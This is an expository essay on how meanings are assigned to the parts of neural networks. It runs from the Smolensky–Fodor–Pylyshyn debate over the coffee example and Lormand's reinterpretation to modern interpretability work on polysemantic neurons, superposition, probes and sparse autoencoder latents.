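# Assigning content to units in distributed neural networks, and telling real context dependence from wrong labels

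## Units, content and the dispute over the coffee example

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing elements, called units, that pass numbers to one another. People who study these networks often assign meanings to their parts, saying for example that one unit stands for a vertical edge or that a pattern of activity stands for coffee. Cognitive scientists and philosophers argued about these assignments in the late 1980s, when networks were small and their builders could choose many of the meanings by hand. The argument matters again because researchers now assign meanings to the inner parts of large language models, where no builder chose them. A wrong assignment can make a part with one fixed meaning seem to change its meaning from setting to setting. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, the philosopher Eric Lormand (1991) diagnosed an error of this kind in an influential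 example about a cup of coffee.

### Units, activations and directions

Each unit holds a single number at any moment, its activation. Connections run between units, and every connection has a strength, or weight. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gives the basic rule: the influence of unit *i* on unit *j* equals the activation of *i* times the weight of the connection from *i* to *j*. An active unit with a positive weight to its neighbour pushes the neighbour's activation up, and one with a negative weight pushes it down. In most networks unit *j* adds up all the influences that reach it and passes the total through a simple function *f*, such as a threshold or an S-shaped curve:

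$$a_j = f\left(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\right)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of unit *j* and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from *i* to *j*.

A user gives a network an input by setting the activations of its input units. Activity then spreads along the connections to the output units, whose values encode the answer. Hidden units lie between the input and output units. Modern designs arrange them in layers, with each layer taking its numbers mainly from the one before. A learning procedure sets the connection weights by running the network on example inputs, comparing the outputs with the correct ones, and adjusting the weights a little each time. The procedure does not specify what value any hidden unit should have. The builder knows what the input and output units stand for because he or she chose the encoding, but has to find out afterwards what a hidden unit stands for, if anything.

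Analysts can study combinations of units as well as single units. The activations of a layer with *n* units form a list of *n* numbers, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. A direction in that layer is a list of *n* weights, $d = (d_1, \dots, d_n)$, which combine the activations into one number, the weighted sum $d \cdot a = d_1 a_1 + \dots + d_n a_n$. A single unit is the special case in which one entry of *d* is 1 and the rest are 0. Every unit in the next layer also starts from a weighted sum, so later parts of a network can depend on a direction as easily as on a single unit.

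A representation is local when one unit carries a meaning by itself. Lormand's example is Rumelhart and McClelland's 1982 model of reading, which has one unit for each word. Units for shapes such as a horizontal bar or a curved top feed into units for each letter at each position, and these letter units activate the word units. In a distributed representation, a pattern over several units carries the meaning. Lormand imagines a version of the reading model in which the letters R, U and N activate a group of units that together represent the word RUN. The pattern for ANT may include some of the same units, so the activity of a shared unit does not show which word is present.

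Most networks mix the two schemes. Smolensky describes one that he and others built from people's descriptions of imagined rooms. It has 40 units, one for each feature of a room, such as a ceiling, a window or a toilet, and the builders computed the weights from how the features occurred together in the descriptions. When the input is a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network settles into a state in which the units for a coffee cup and a coffee pot are on and those for a fireplace and a computer are off. No unit stands for a kitchen or a bathroom. A typical bathroom is represented by a pattern over the 40 units, though the builders gave each unit its own meaning.

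### What a content claim asserts

Writing "coffee" beside a unit in a diagram does not give the unit the content *coffee*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn insisted on this distinction in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), using a toy network of three nodes labelled "A&B", "A" and "B". Activity in the first node causes activity in the other two, so the network seems to infer A, and B, from their conjunction. Replacing the labels with any others leaves the activations and their order unchanged, because the labels play no part in how the network runs. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that the labels may have affected how the network was built, if the designer consulted them when wiring it. A label is the analyst's hypothesis about a unit's content, and it needs evidence other than the label itself.

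The philosopher Timo Freiesleben, in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), proposes what that evidence should be. He leaves aside the disputed question of what concepts are and works from the roles that most people agree they play. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, give his definition in two parts. A part *U* of a prediction model represents a learned concept *C* when:

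1. *U* activates when the input contains instances of *C*;
2. manipulating *U* changes the functional role of *C* in the prediction.

In Freiesleben's own example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it makes the network fail at common sums it used to get right.

A hidden unit could switch on whenever a text mentions coffee but have outgoing weights that are all zero. An observer could use it to detect coffee perfectly, but no output would depend on it. The second condition excludes such units. The first condition is too weak because it requires *U* to be active when *C* is present but doesn't specify what *U* does when *C* is absent. Under this definition, a unit that is always on, and on which every output depends, represents addition and everything else. Anyone who applies the definition has to add that *U* stays mostly inactive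 without *C*. The title of Ronge and colleagues' paper refers to a problem of this sort, a "coffee" feature that activates on coffins. They use the two conditions as a working hypothesis for judging features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a language model.

Smolensky's own theory of content applies on a larger scale than the single unit. On his hypothesis, a system's internal states represent its surroundings correctly to the extent that the system meets its goals there. If the goal is prediction, a state represents correctly if it leads to correct predictions. He accepts that one cannot in general trace a failure to any particular state or component of a state. The theory is hard to reconcile with claims about single units, because it allows a unit's content to be derived, at best, from the success of the whole system. Yet each unit in his coffee example has its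 own content.

### What Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded

Fodor and Pylyshyn were defending the hypothesis of a language of thought, on which the mind computes with symbols that have other symbols as literal parts, much as a sentence contains words. They rest much of their case on what they call systematicity, which means, for example, that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A tourist who had memorised an English phrase book might know one of those sentences and not the other, because he learned each phrase separately, but native speakers do not have such gaps. Shared parts would explain systematicity, since both thoughts would contain the same symbols for John, the girl and loving, in a different arrangement.

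The explanation works only if the parts keep their meanings. Fodor and Pylyshyn's principle of compositionality states that an item must make approximately the same contribution to every expression that contains it. "Brown cow" entails "brown" because the word means the same in the phrase as it does alone. In "kick the bucket", the words lose their usual meanings, so knowing what each one means is little help in understanding the phrase.

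They argued that networks have no such parts. The node labelled "A&B" sends activity to the node labelled "A" but does not contain it. In their view, spreading a concept over many small features does not change this. If the pattern for *cup* includes an active unit for having a handle, that records a relation of meaning between two predicates, as a definition might. The expression "has a handle" is still not part of the expression "cup", just as "unmarried man" is not part of the word "bachelor".

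Smolensky replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument applies only to networks with one unit per meaning. In a distributed network, he argued, a mental state is a pattern whose subpatterns can also have meanings, although in a looser way than the classical theory requires. He illustrated this with the example of coffee.

### Subtracting the cup

The method came from the opposing side. In a debate at the 1984 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, Pylyshyn suggested that a network's representation of coffee would be its representation of a cup with coffee minus its representation of a cup without coffee. Smolensky carried out the subtraction on an imaginary network whose units stand for small perceptual features, or microfeatures. He called the scheme crude, and thought that a proper one would use features below the level of everyday concepts. With 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive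 one, his example comes out like this:

| Microfeature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brown liquid with flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brown liquid with curved sides and bottom surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brown liquid contacting porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Smolensky wrote that the five remaining features represent coffee "in some sense", but coffee in the context of a cup. The liquid's curve and the porcelain both come from the cup. An analyst could instead start from a can with coffee, a tree with coffee or a man with coffee. Lormand reports the results from a manuscript that Smolensky wrote in 1989. Without the can, what remains is burnt-smelling granules stacked in a cylinder; without the tree, brown beans hanging in mid-air; and without the man,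 a cup with coffee, presumably the one in his hand.

If coffee had one pattern in all contexts, the differences would agree:

$$v(\text{cup with coffee}) - v(\text{cup}) = v(\text{can with coffee}) - v(\text{can}) = v(\text{tree with coffee}) - v(\text{tree})$$

where *v* is the list of activations for each case. In Smolensky's example they plainly do not. Real networks sometimes come close to an equation of this form. Ronge and colleagues recall a result from 2013 by Mikolov and others, whose network had learned vectors for words such that $v(\text{king}) - v(\text{man}) + v(\text{woman}) \approx v(\text{queen})$. Rearranged, king minus man roughly equals queen minus woman, so whatever separates a monarch from a commoner stays about the same across the two contexts. How far a difference carries over from one context to another is thus something that one can measure in a given network. Smolensky's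 coffee network existed only on paper, and he chose its features himself.

Smolensky concluded that coffee is represented by a family of patterns linked by family resemblance, not by any single pattern. The pattern for a cup with coffee can be split into a coffee part and a cup part, but only approximately, because a feature like *brown liquid contacting porcelain* involves both. He held that a symbol in a distributed network has its context inside it, in the units that make it up, rather than in the surrounding symbols, as in a sentence. If this is right, distributed networks have meaningful parts, contrary to what Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, but still do not amount to a language of thought, because the parts lack the constant meanings that such a language needs.

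Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with an example in their article of the same year. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" has a somewhat different meaning in each premise, the conclusion no longer follows. Calling the meanings similar does not help without specifying what kind of similarity keeps the inference valid. Transitivity is not enough, because "furrier than" is also transitive, but the fact that rabbits are furrier than Ferraris implies nothing about the speed of turtles and Ferraris.

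They also suspected that people see more context dependence than there is. "Chicken" means an animal in "feed the chicken" and a food in "chicken to eat", but the context only selects between two meanings the word already has. If context could create the animal meaning, "feed the pork" should also be acceptable. A good book, a good rest and a good fight are good in different ways, but "good" may have the same meaning in all three phrases, roughly *answering to the relevant interest in things of that sort*. If someone glossed it as *pleasant to read*, its meaning would seem to change from one phrase to the next.

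### Lormand's reinterpretation

Lormand was similarly suspicious of the coffee patterns, although he did not think that Fodor and Pylyshyn had proved their case. He thought they had pictured distributed symbols as separate groups of units and overlooked schemes in which many symbols are patterns over the same units. He still wanted to show that the coffee example was not a counterexample to a language of thought.

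Smolensky gave no argument that context dependence counts against a language of thought, so Lormand begins by supplying one. Suppose a symbol *a* means one thing as part of *Fa* and another as part of *Ga*. Then the meaning of the part depends on the whole, whereas in a compositional language the meaning of the whole depends on the parts. Constant meaning is therefore at least a plausible requirement for a language of thought, so it matters a good deal whether the coffee pattern really changes its meaning.

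He argues that it does not, and that Smolensky simply assigned it the wrong content. Smolensky says what each unit means and then says that the six together mean *cup with coffee*. But if one active unit means *upright container* and another means *hot liquid*, the obvious thing for the pair to mean is *upright container and hot liquid*. The content of a pattern is then the conjunction of the contents of its units. Read in this way, the pattern that the subtraction leaves behind means a hot brown liquid with a burnt odour, with curved sides, and with its bottom touching porcelain. Lormand writes it out in the notation of logic:

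$$\text{HotLiquid}(x) \;\&\; \text{BurntOdor}(x) \;\&\; \text{BrownLiquidContactingPorcelain}(x) \;\&\; \text{BrownLiquidWithCurvedSidesAndBottom}(x)$$

The pattern has this content wherever it occurs. It also satisfies Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions for a complex symbol, because its parts, the active units, are themselves symbols, and their meanings determine the meaning of the whole.

Lormand has a test to decide between the two labels for these six units. A pattern that means *cup with coffee* should respond, at least ideally, to cups containing dried coffee or coffee beans. By Smolensky's own description, this pattern does not, because the units for hot brown liquid stay off in those cases. The narrower label predicts this result. Lormand says "at least ideally" because any representation can misfire in bad light without changing its meaning, so only a failure under good conditions is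 evidence against the label. In a note, Lormand adds that a cup of fake coffee, hot and brown and with the right smell, might well activate all six units. The broad label would then be wrong in both directions, since it would cover coffee that doesn't activate the full pattern and exclude imitations that do.

On this reading, the subtractions for the cup, the can, the tree and the man give four different contents rather than one content in four contexts. The man is the clearest case, because what remains there includes a cup, and a cup is not part of coffee. Lormand also distinguishes two senses of "context dependence". It can mean that a symbol's content changes with its surroundings, or that the same content has different symbols in different surroundings. Even if all of Smolensky's patterns mean coffee, he has shown only that coffee has several symbols. That is compatible with a language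 of thought, provided each symbol would mean coffee on its own.

Smolensky holds that a family resemblance unites the different coffee patterns. Lormand denies that having every pattern in the family is enough for a system to represent coffee. The system might represent hot brown liquids, burnt-smelling granules and hanging beans without marking them as the same kind of stuff. As far as Smolensky has shown, the system needs a further symbol that it can apply to all of them to do that. This symbol would mean the same thing in every context, so it would be the representation of coffee that Smolensky said was missing.

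A network could easily contain a unit that activates on coffee in a cup, in a can or on a tree. This extra unit could have positive weights from the units for hot brown liquid, burnt-smelling granules and hanging beans, and a threshold low enough for any of these groups to switch it on. If the network's later outputs about coffee depended on this unit, removing it would change what the network did about coffee. The unit would then meet both of Freiesleben's conditions.

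### Replies open to Smolensky

Smolensky's article already offers a partial answer. Smolensky wrote that the coffee patterns share features, and that these features are directly responsible for the patterns' common effects on later processing. Approximate sameness would then play nearly the same role as exact sameness does in a symbolic system. Lormand replies that nothing in the example makes the patterns more alike, in causally relevant ways, than any random set of patterns would be. Lormand seems to be right about the lists as Smolensky gives them, because liquid touching porcelain and beans hanging in mid-air have little in common. The patterns in a trained network might share far more features than those in an invented one, in which case Smolensky's claim could be true of that network.

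It is not clear that this would help Smolensky. If a component shared by all the coffee patterns drives their common processing, then it is present in every context with the same effect, and it is a good candidate for the further symbol. Lormand says in a note that the symbol could be a shared part of this kind. A thought experiment of Martin Davies's, which Lormand discusses for another purpose, supports the same conclusion. A drinks machine accepts four kinds of token and delivers coffee or tea, with or without milk. If a single mechanism explains why two kinds of token both yield coffee, the two kinds must share some property that the mechanism is sensitive to, such as being round. Similarly, if one process in a network handles coffee in cups and coffee in cans alike, the two patterns must share something that the process responds to, perhaps only a high value along one direction. Smolensky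 could still avoid this conclusion if separate processes handled each case and merely happened to give similar results.

Lormand sketches another possible reply for Smolensky. The hot-liquid pattern might share enough units with the granules pattern, and the granules pattern might share a different set of units with the beans pattern. The system could then class liquid and beans as the same stuff by finding the chain of overlaps between them, even if no units were common to all three. Lormand does not know whether such a search could follow only the right chains, since coffee also overlaps with tea, and coffee beans with cocoa beans. He also finds no sign that Smolensky had this in mind.

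One could also deny that the narrower label makes the broader one wrong. On a relaxed view of content, the pattern might mean *coffee* just as legitimately as *hot brown liquid with a burnt odour*. Lormand grants that someone might hold this view, but replies that it would remove the contrast Smolensky draws between networks and symbol systems. By the same loose standard, the English phrases "hot brown liquid" and "hanging brown beans" would also be context-dependent representations of coffee, as would the matching phrases in a language of thought. This seems decisive as a reply to Smolensky, but it is less helpful to an analyst who has no stake in the language of thought and only wants to know what to call a pattern, since that analyst still has to pick a standard.

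A different difficulty comes from Lormand's allies Fodor and Pylyshyn, who point out that a set of active features does not record which features belong together. If one unit stands for John as the one who acts, another for Mary as the one acted upon, and so on for Bill, Sally, loving and hating, then the same six units are active for the thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally as for the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Lormand's formula uses the same *x* in every conjunct, which makes the hot thing, the burnt-smelling thing and the thing against the porcelain one object, but the active units do not establish that they are. A cup of hot water next to a cup of cold coffee could activate the units for hot liquid, burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain together. It is therefore safer to assign the units a weaker content: there is a hot liquid, there is a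 burnt odour, and so on. This does not affect his main point, because the weaker content is just as constant across contexts and even further from *coffee*.

Smolensky and Fodor's side argued in print for years about systematicity, using more elaborate networks as examples. In *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder listed models proposed as answers to the 1988 challenge and judged it generally unclear whether they were answers. According to Fodor's *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Smolensky had announced that the problem was solved in principle, with patterns of unit activity that encode the tree structures of the classical theory. Fodor says in his subtitle that the solution "still doesn't work". Murat Aydede writes in *Language of Thought* that the core of these attempts is the claim that networks can have a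 combinatorial syntax and processes sensitive to it. Such a syntax is very different from the loose family of patterns in the coffee example.

Lormand's relabelling also did not work for some of the newer schemes. Van Gelder had pointed to networks in which the pattern for *a cup with coffee and white sugar* has no subpattern for *sugar* or for *white*, though a reliable procedure can recover both. Such a pattern offers no list of contents to conjoin, so Lormand needed a separate argument. He says that the pattern works like an abbreviation, and that to draw conclusions about breakfast from it, a system must first regenerate symbols for the cup and for the coffee with sugar, then use them together as parts of one complex symbol.

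### What the reinterpretation takes for granted

Lormand's reading of the coffee patterns depends entirely on the first column of the table, which gives the contents of the single units. He adopts these contents as Smolensky stipulated them and asks only what they represent together. He holds that his argument does not depend on which contents the units have, and that it would apply equally to microfeatures that ordinary language has no good words for. The argument does require that each unit has a content, that someone can find out what it is, and that it stays the same when the neighbouring units change.

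Suppose the unit labelled *hot liquid* responded to hot liquids when the unit for a container was on, and to hot weather when a unit for the outdoors was on. The conjunction rule would then give the same group of units different meanings in different contexts, and the context dependence that Lormand removed from the pattern would reappear in one of its parts. He could again reply that the label was wrong and that the unit had always meant something else, such as *heat*. But he could no longer work out the better label from the known meanings of smaller parts, because a single unit has none. He would have to look at what activates the unit and how the network uses it.

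The units of a trained network come without labels. Learning sets the weights of the hidden units without regard to anyone's vocabulary, and Smolensky expected realistic microfeatures to lie below the level of everyday concepts. Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Ronge and colleagues note that researchers now widely accept that a layer may encode more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. It is therefore not obvious that single units are the right things to label. The test with dried coffee and coffee beans is still a good way to check any proposed label. To apply the rest of Lormand's argument to a trained network, an analyst would first have to establish the contents, which Smolensky could stipulate in his example.

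## Choosing between neurons, directions and learned latents

An analyst labeling part of a trained network must first choose the part. The obvious candidates are single units, which language model researchers usually call neurons. The alternatives are directions in a layer and the latents that a second network learns from the layer's activations. A poor choice can by itself produce apparent context dependence, because a part that mixes several features will seem to stand for whichever one is present.

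### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network represents three input features, A, B and C, in a layer with only two neurons. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so the three features have directions 120 degrees apart. Measured from A toward B, neuron 1 lies at 45 degrees and neuron 2 at 135 degrees. A feature present at strength 1 adds to each neuron's activation the cosine of the angle between the feature's direction and the neuron's. When several features are present, their contributions add up.

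| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Direction of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.97 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.97 | −0.26 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| A and C | −0.26 | −0.97 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 looks polysemantic, since it responds to A, responds weakly to B and is strongly negative for C. In a collection of text where A and C occur but B never does, the neuron is positive only when A is present, so an analyst would label it "A". Another analyst, whose collection contains B and C but never A, would find it positive only when B is present and label it "B". The neuron computes the same weighted sum in both collections, and both labels are wrong. If the analysts compared labels, they might mistakenly conclude that the neuron's meaning changes with the kind of text.

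The direction of A, which is 0.71 times neuron 1 minus 0.71 times neuron 2, does much better. Its reading is positive when A is present and negative when A is absent, except when all three features occur together and cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Even then, the reading for A drops from 1 to 0.5 when B or C is also present. The drop comes from interference between overlapping directions, but an analyst could easily mistake it for an effect of context on A's meaning.

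Networks have a way to suppress some of the interference. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, explain that a common activation function, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. A later neuron that reads the direction of A through a ReLU gets 1 for A alone and 0 for B or C alone. How much interference remains depends on how the features occur in the data. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure it for a pair of learned features *i* and *j* as

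$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap of their directions (−0.5 for A and B), $\pi_{ij}$ is how often they are active together, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations when they are. If A and B never occur together, they do not interfere at all, however much their directions overlap.

### Why neurons are polysemantic

Real networks contain many neurons like neuron 1. Black and colleagues show one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT2-Medium, responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. According to the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 found short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2.

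*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for calling a neuron polysemantic. Much as in Freiesleben's definition, two distinct concepts must each activate the neuron strongly, and intervening on it must affect the network's behaviour with regard to both.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, as in the worked example. A plane can hold only a few directions without large overlaps, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore store far more features than it has neurons, with little interference as long as only a few features are active at a time.

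Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the share of a dimension that each feature gets. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, with a length that reflects how strongly the layer represents it, then its capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{(d_i \cdot d_i)^2}{\sum_j (d_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

In the worked example, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, and the three together use up the two dimensions. In Scherlis and colleagues' toy model, the best solution has a whole dimension for each of the most important features, has less important ones share dimensions, and leaves out the least important. Sparser inputs lead to more sharing.

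Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. They cite a result by Lecomte and others that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for all the features. One way this can happen is through a rotated code. If a layer of two neurons stores two perpendicular features, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the axes to line up with the features separates them completely, but no rotation can do this for three features in a plane.

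A network may have good reason to use a rotated code. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a four-neuron network that multiplies two numbers, *x* and *y*. The natural method uses the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

so the neurons work with the sum and the difference of the inputs. An analyst who varied *x* and *y* one at a time would conclude that the neurons mix two concepts. Each neuron would have had a single content all along, and the analyst would have been looking for the wrong one.

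Rotation is more likely in some parts of a language model than in others. Most language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its results to a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). This list is called the residual stream. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so features there may lie in any direction. Transformer layers also contain blocks of hidden neurons, and each of these neurons passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons.

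Some codes may be nonlinear, so directions alone would not capture them. Black and colleagues multiplied all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 by the same factor, which changes their size but not their direction. This still changed the network's output. When they scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. Larger activations push some later neurons over their thresholds, which alters the directions in later layers. A direction's label may therefore be right only within the normal range of activation sizes, and outside that range the direction will seem to mean something else.

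A code might also be compositional in the way binary numerals are. With three on-off neurons, a network could give eight memorised items the codes 000 to 111. Each neuron would be on for four items, which might have nothing in common, and no direction would correspond to anything more natural. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* treats such codes as possible, especially when a network memorises a lot of arbitrary data. However, it does not demonstrate polysemantic neurons without superposition in a real model, and it attributes a substantial fraction of the observed cases to superposition.

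### Directions from labelled examples

To find the direction for a concept, an analyst needs activations from inputs that have the concept and from inputs that lack it. One method is to train a linear probe, usually by logistic regression. The training finds weights *w* and a constant *b* for which

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for activations *a* from the first group and close to 0 for those from the second. The weights *w* are then the direction. The other common method subtracts the average activations of the two groups:

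$$d = \bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}$$

This is Smolensky's subtraction of an empty cup from a cup with coffee, but with averages instead of single cases. Averaging over examples of coffee in cups, in cans and on trees should cancel much of what is specific to any one setting. If all the examples show coffee in cups, the direction will partly encode cups, and the label "coffee" may fail for coffee in a can.

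The direction also depends on which inputs without the concept are chosen. In the worked example, if those inputs are Bs and Cs in equal numbers, the difference of means points exactly along A. If they are all Bs, the difference points 30 degrees away from A, and its reading for C is 0 instead of negative. Two analysts could therefore find different directions for the same feature in the same layer. Neither method tests Freiesleben's second condition, which requires an intervention on the network.

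### Latents from a sparse autoencoder

Both methods can find only concepts for which someone has collected examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of a layer, recorded on a large amount of text, as sums of a few latents. Its encoder turns the activations *a* into a list of latent activations *f*, and its decoder turns these back into an approximation of *a*:

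$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative or small values to zero, which leaves most latents off. Each latent has one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when it is active, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In the standard design, training minimises the loss

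$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the total activation of the latents, which favours reconstructions that use few of them. Designers usually fix the length of each decoder column at 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the SAE could shrink its activations and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser. TopK SAEs, a popular variant, enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the *k* largest activations for each token.

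The designer also chooses the number of latents, or width, and usually makes it larger than the layer's number of dimensions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions.

An SAE with three latents, trained on data like that in the worked example, could learn the directions of A, B and C without anyone naming them. But the SAE is trained to find the description of the activations that minimizes its loss, which may not be the description the network uses.

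### Latents that fall silent

One consequence is absorption, in which a latent for a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, first produced it with artificial data. They built inputs from four features with perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent learned one of them. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, just as the word "short" occurs only where a word begins with S. Latent 0 then switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and latent 1 supplied the directions of both features.

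The change occurs because the loss penalizes total activation. With decoder columns of length 1, two separate latents need a total activation of 2 to reconstruct both features, while a single latent that points midway between the two directions needs only √2, about 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One of its SAEs has a latent, number 6510, that seems to mean "starts with S". It detects such words with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. But it does not activate on the word "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe detects the initial S. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe direction is only 0.12 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent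 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

The model depends on the part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe's direction. Zeroing this latent reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

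The network's feature has not changed on "short", since the S direction is still present and still affects the answer. Only latent 6510 has gaps, and an accurate label would have to list them. Anyone who trusted the current label would think that the latent means "starts with S" in most words and something narrower in a few. Lormand's test of dried coffee and coffee beans would expose the gaps, provided the analyst checks cases that fall under the label, not only inputs on which the latent is active.

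To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues take words whose first letter the probe gets right. They count an absorption when all the main latents for that letter are silent and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the spelling:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorptions}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the feature or the main latent is only weakly active.

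Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found that absorption appeared as they increased the number of latents in SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories. With 300 latents, one responded to female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

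Their remedy is to train nested dictionaries together, so that the loss adds up the errors of reconstructions from the first $m_1$ latents, the first $m_2$ and so on:

$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert a - \hat{a}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{a}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. The early latents must reconstruct well without the later ones, so a general latent cannot stay inactive on "Lily" just because a more specialised latent later in the list covers it. On Gemma-2-2B, this greatly reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse.

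### Splitting and dictionary width

Sometimes several latents divide a concept between them without leaving gaps. In another Gemma SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that begin with a lower-case "l" and another for words that begin with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they train a probe on only the best *k* latents. If adding one more latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they treat the group as a split feature. Adding a second latent raises the score sharply for L but hardly at all for N.

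Splitting could be mistaken for context dependence only in the weaker of Lormand's senses, in which the same content has different symbols in different contexts. Neither L latent changes its meaning, but an analyst who knew about only one would underestimate how often the network represents the letter.

Some early researchers hoped that a wide enough SAE would list the network's true features. Leask and colleagues tested this by adding latents from an SAE of width 1,536, one at a time, to one of width 768. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it got worse, the latent repeated information the smaller SAE already had. Latents generally improved the reconstruction if their cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this threshold, 657 of the 1,536 latents carried information that the smaller SAE had missed,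 including one for the phrase "make sure".

Wide SAEs have the opposite problem, which is that they merge separate features into one latent. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs two active latents to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one, which lowers the loss.

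The wider SAE has no single latent for blue, only separate latents for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles. Smolensky's coffee example has the same structure, and an analyst might conclude, as he did, that the network has only a family of context-bound representations. That would be wrong here, because it is only the SAE that lacks a context-independent representation of blue. Of all the faults of latents, this one seems the most likely to mislead someone looking for context dependence.

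To look for merged features in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 elements and described each latent with about four of them. The elements for an Albert Einstein latent included ones for scientists, famous people, German things and words with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's elements, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

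The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the latents' directions, leaving almost half unexplained. Even so, "Einstein" is hard to regard as a basic feature of GPT-2. The claim that GPT-2 has an Einstein feature applies to the model as described by a dictionary of a certain width.

### Different latents from different random seeds

SAEs with the same width and training data can also differ, because training starts from random weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in these initial weights. Each had 16,384 latents and kept 64 of them active per token. For every latent in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. Of these latents, 52.2% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least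 95% of the other SAEs, and 9.8% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

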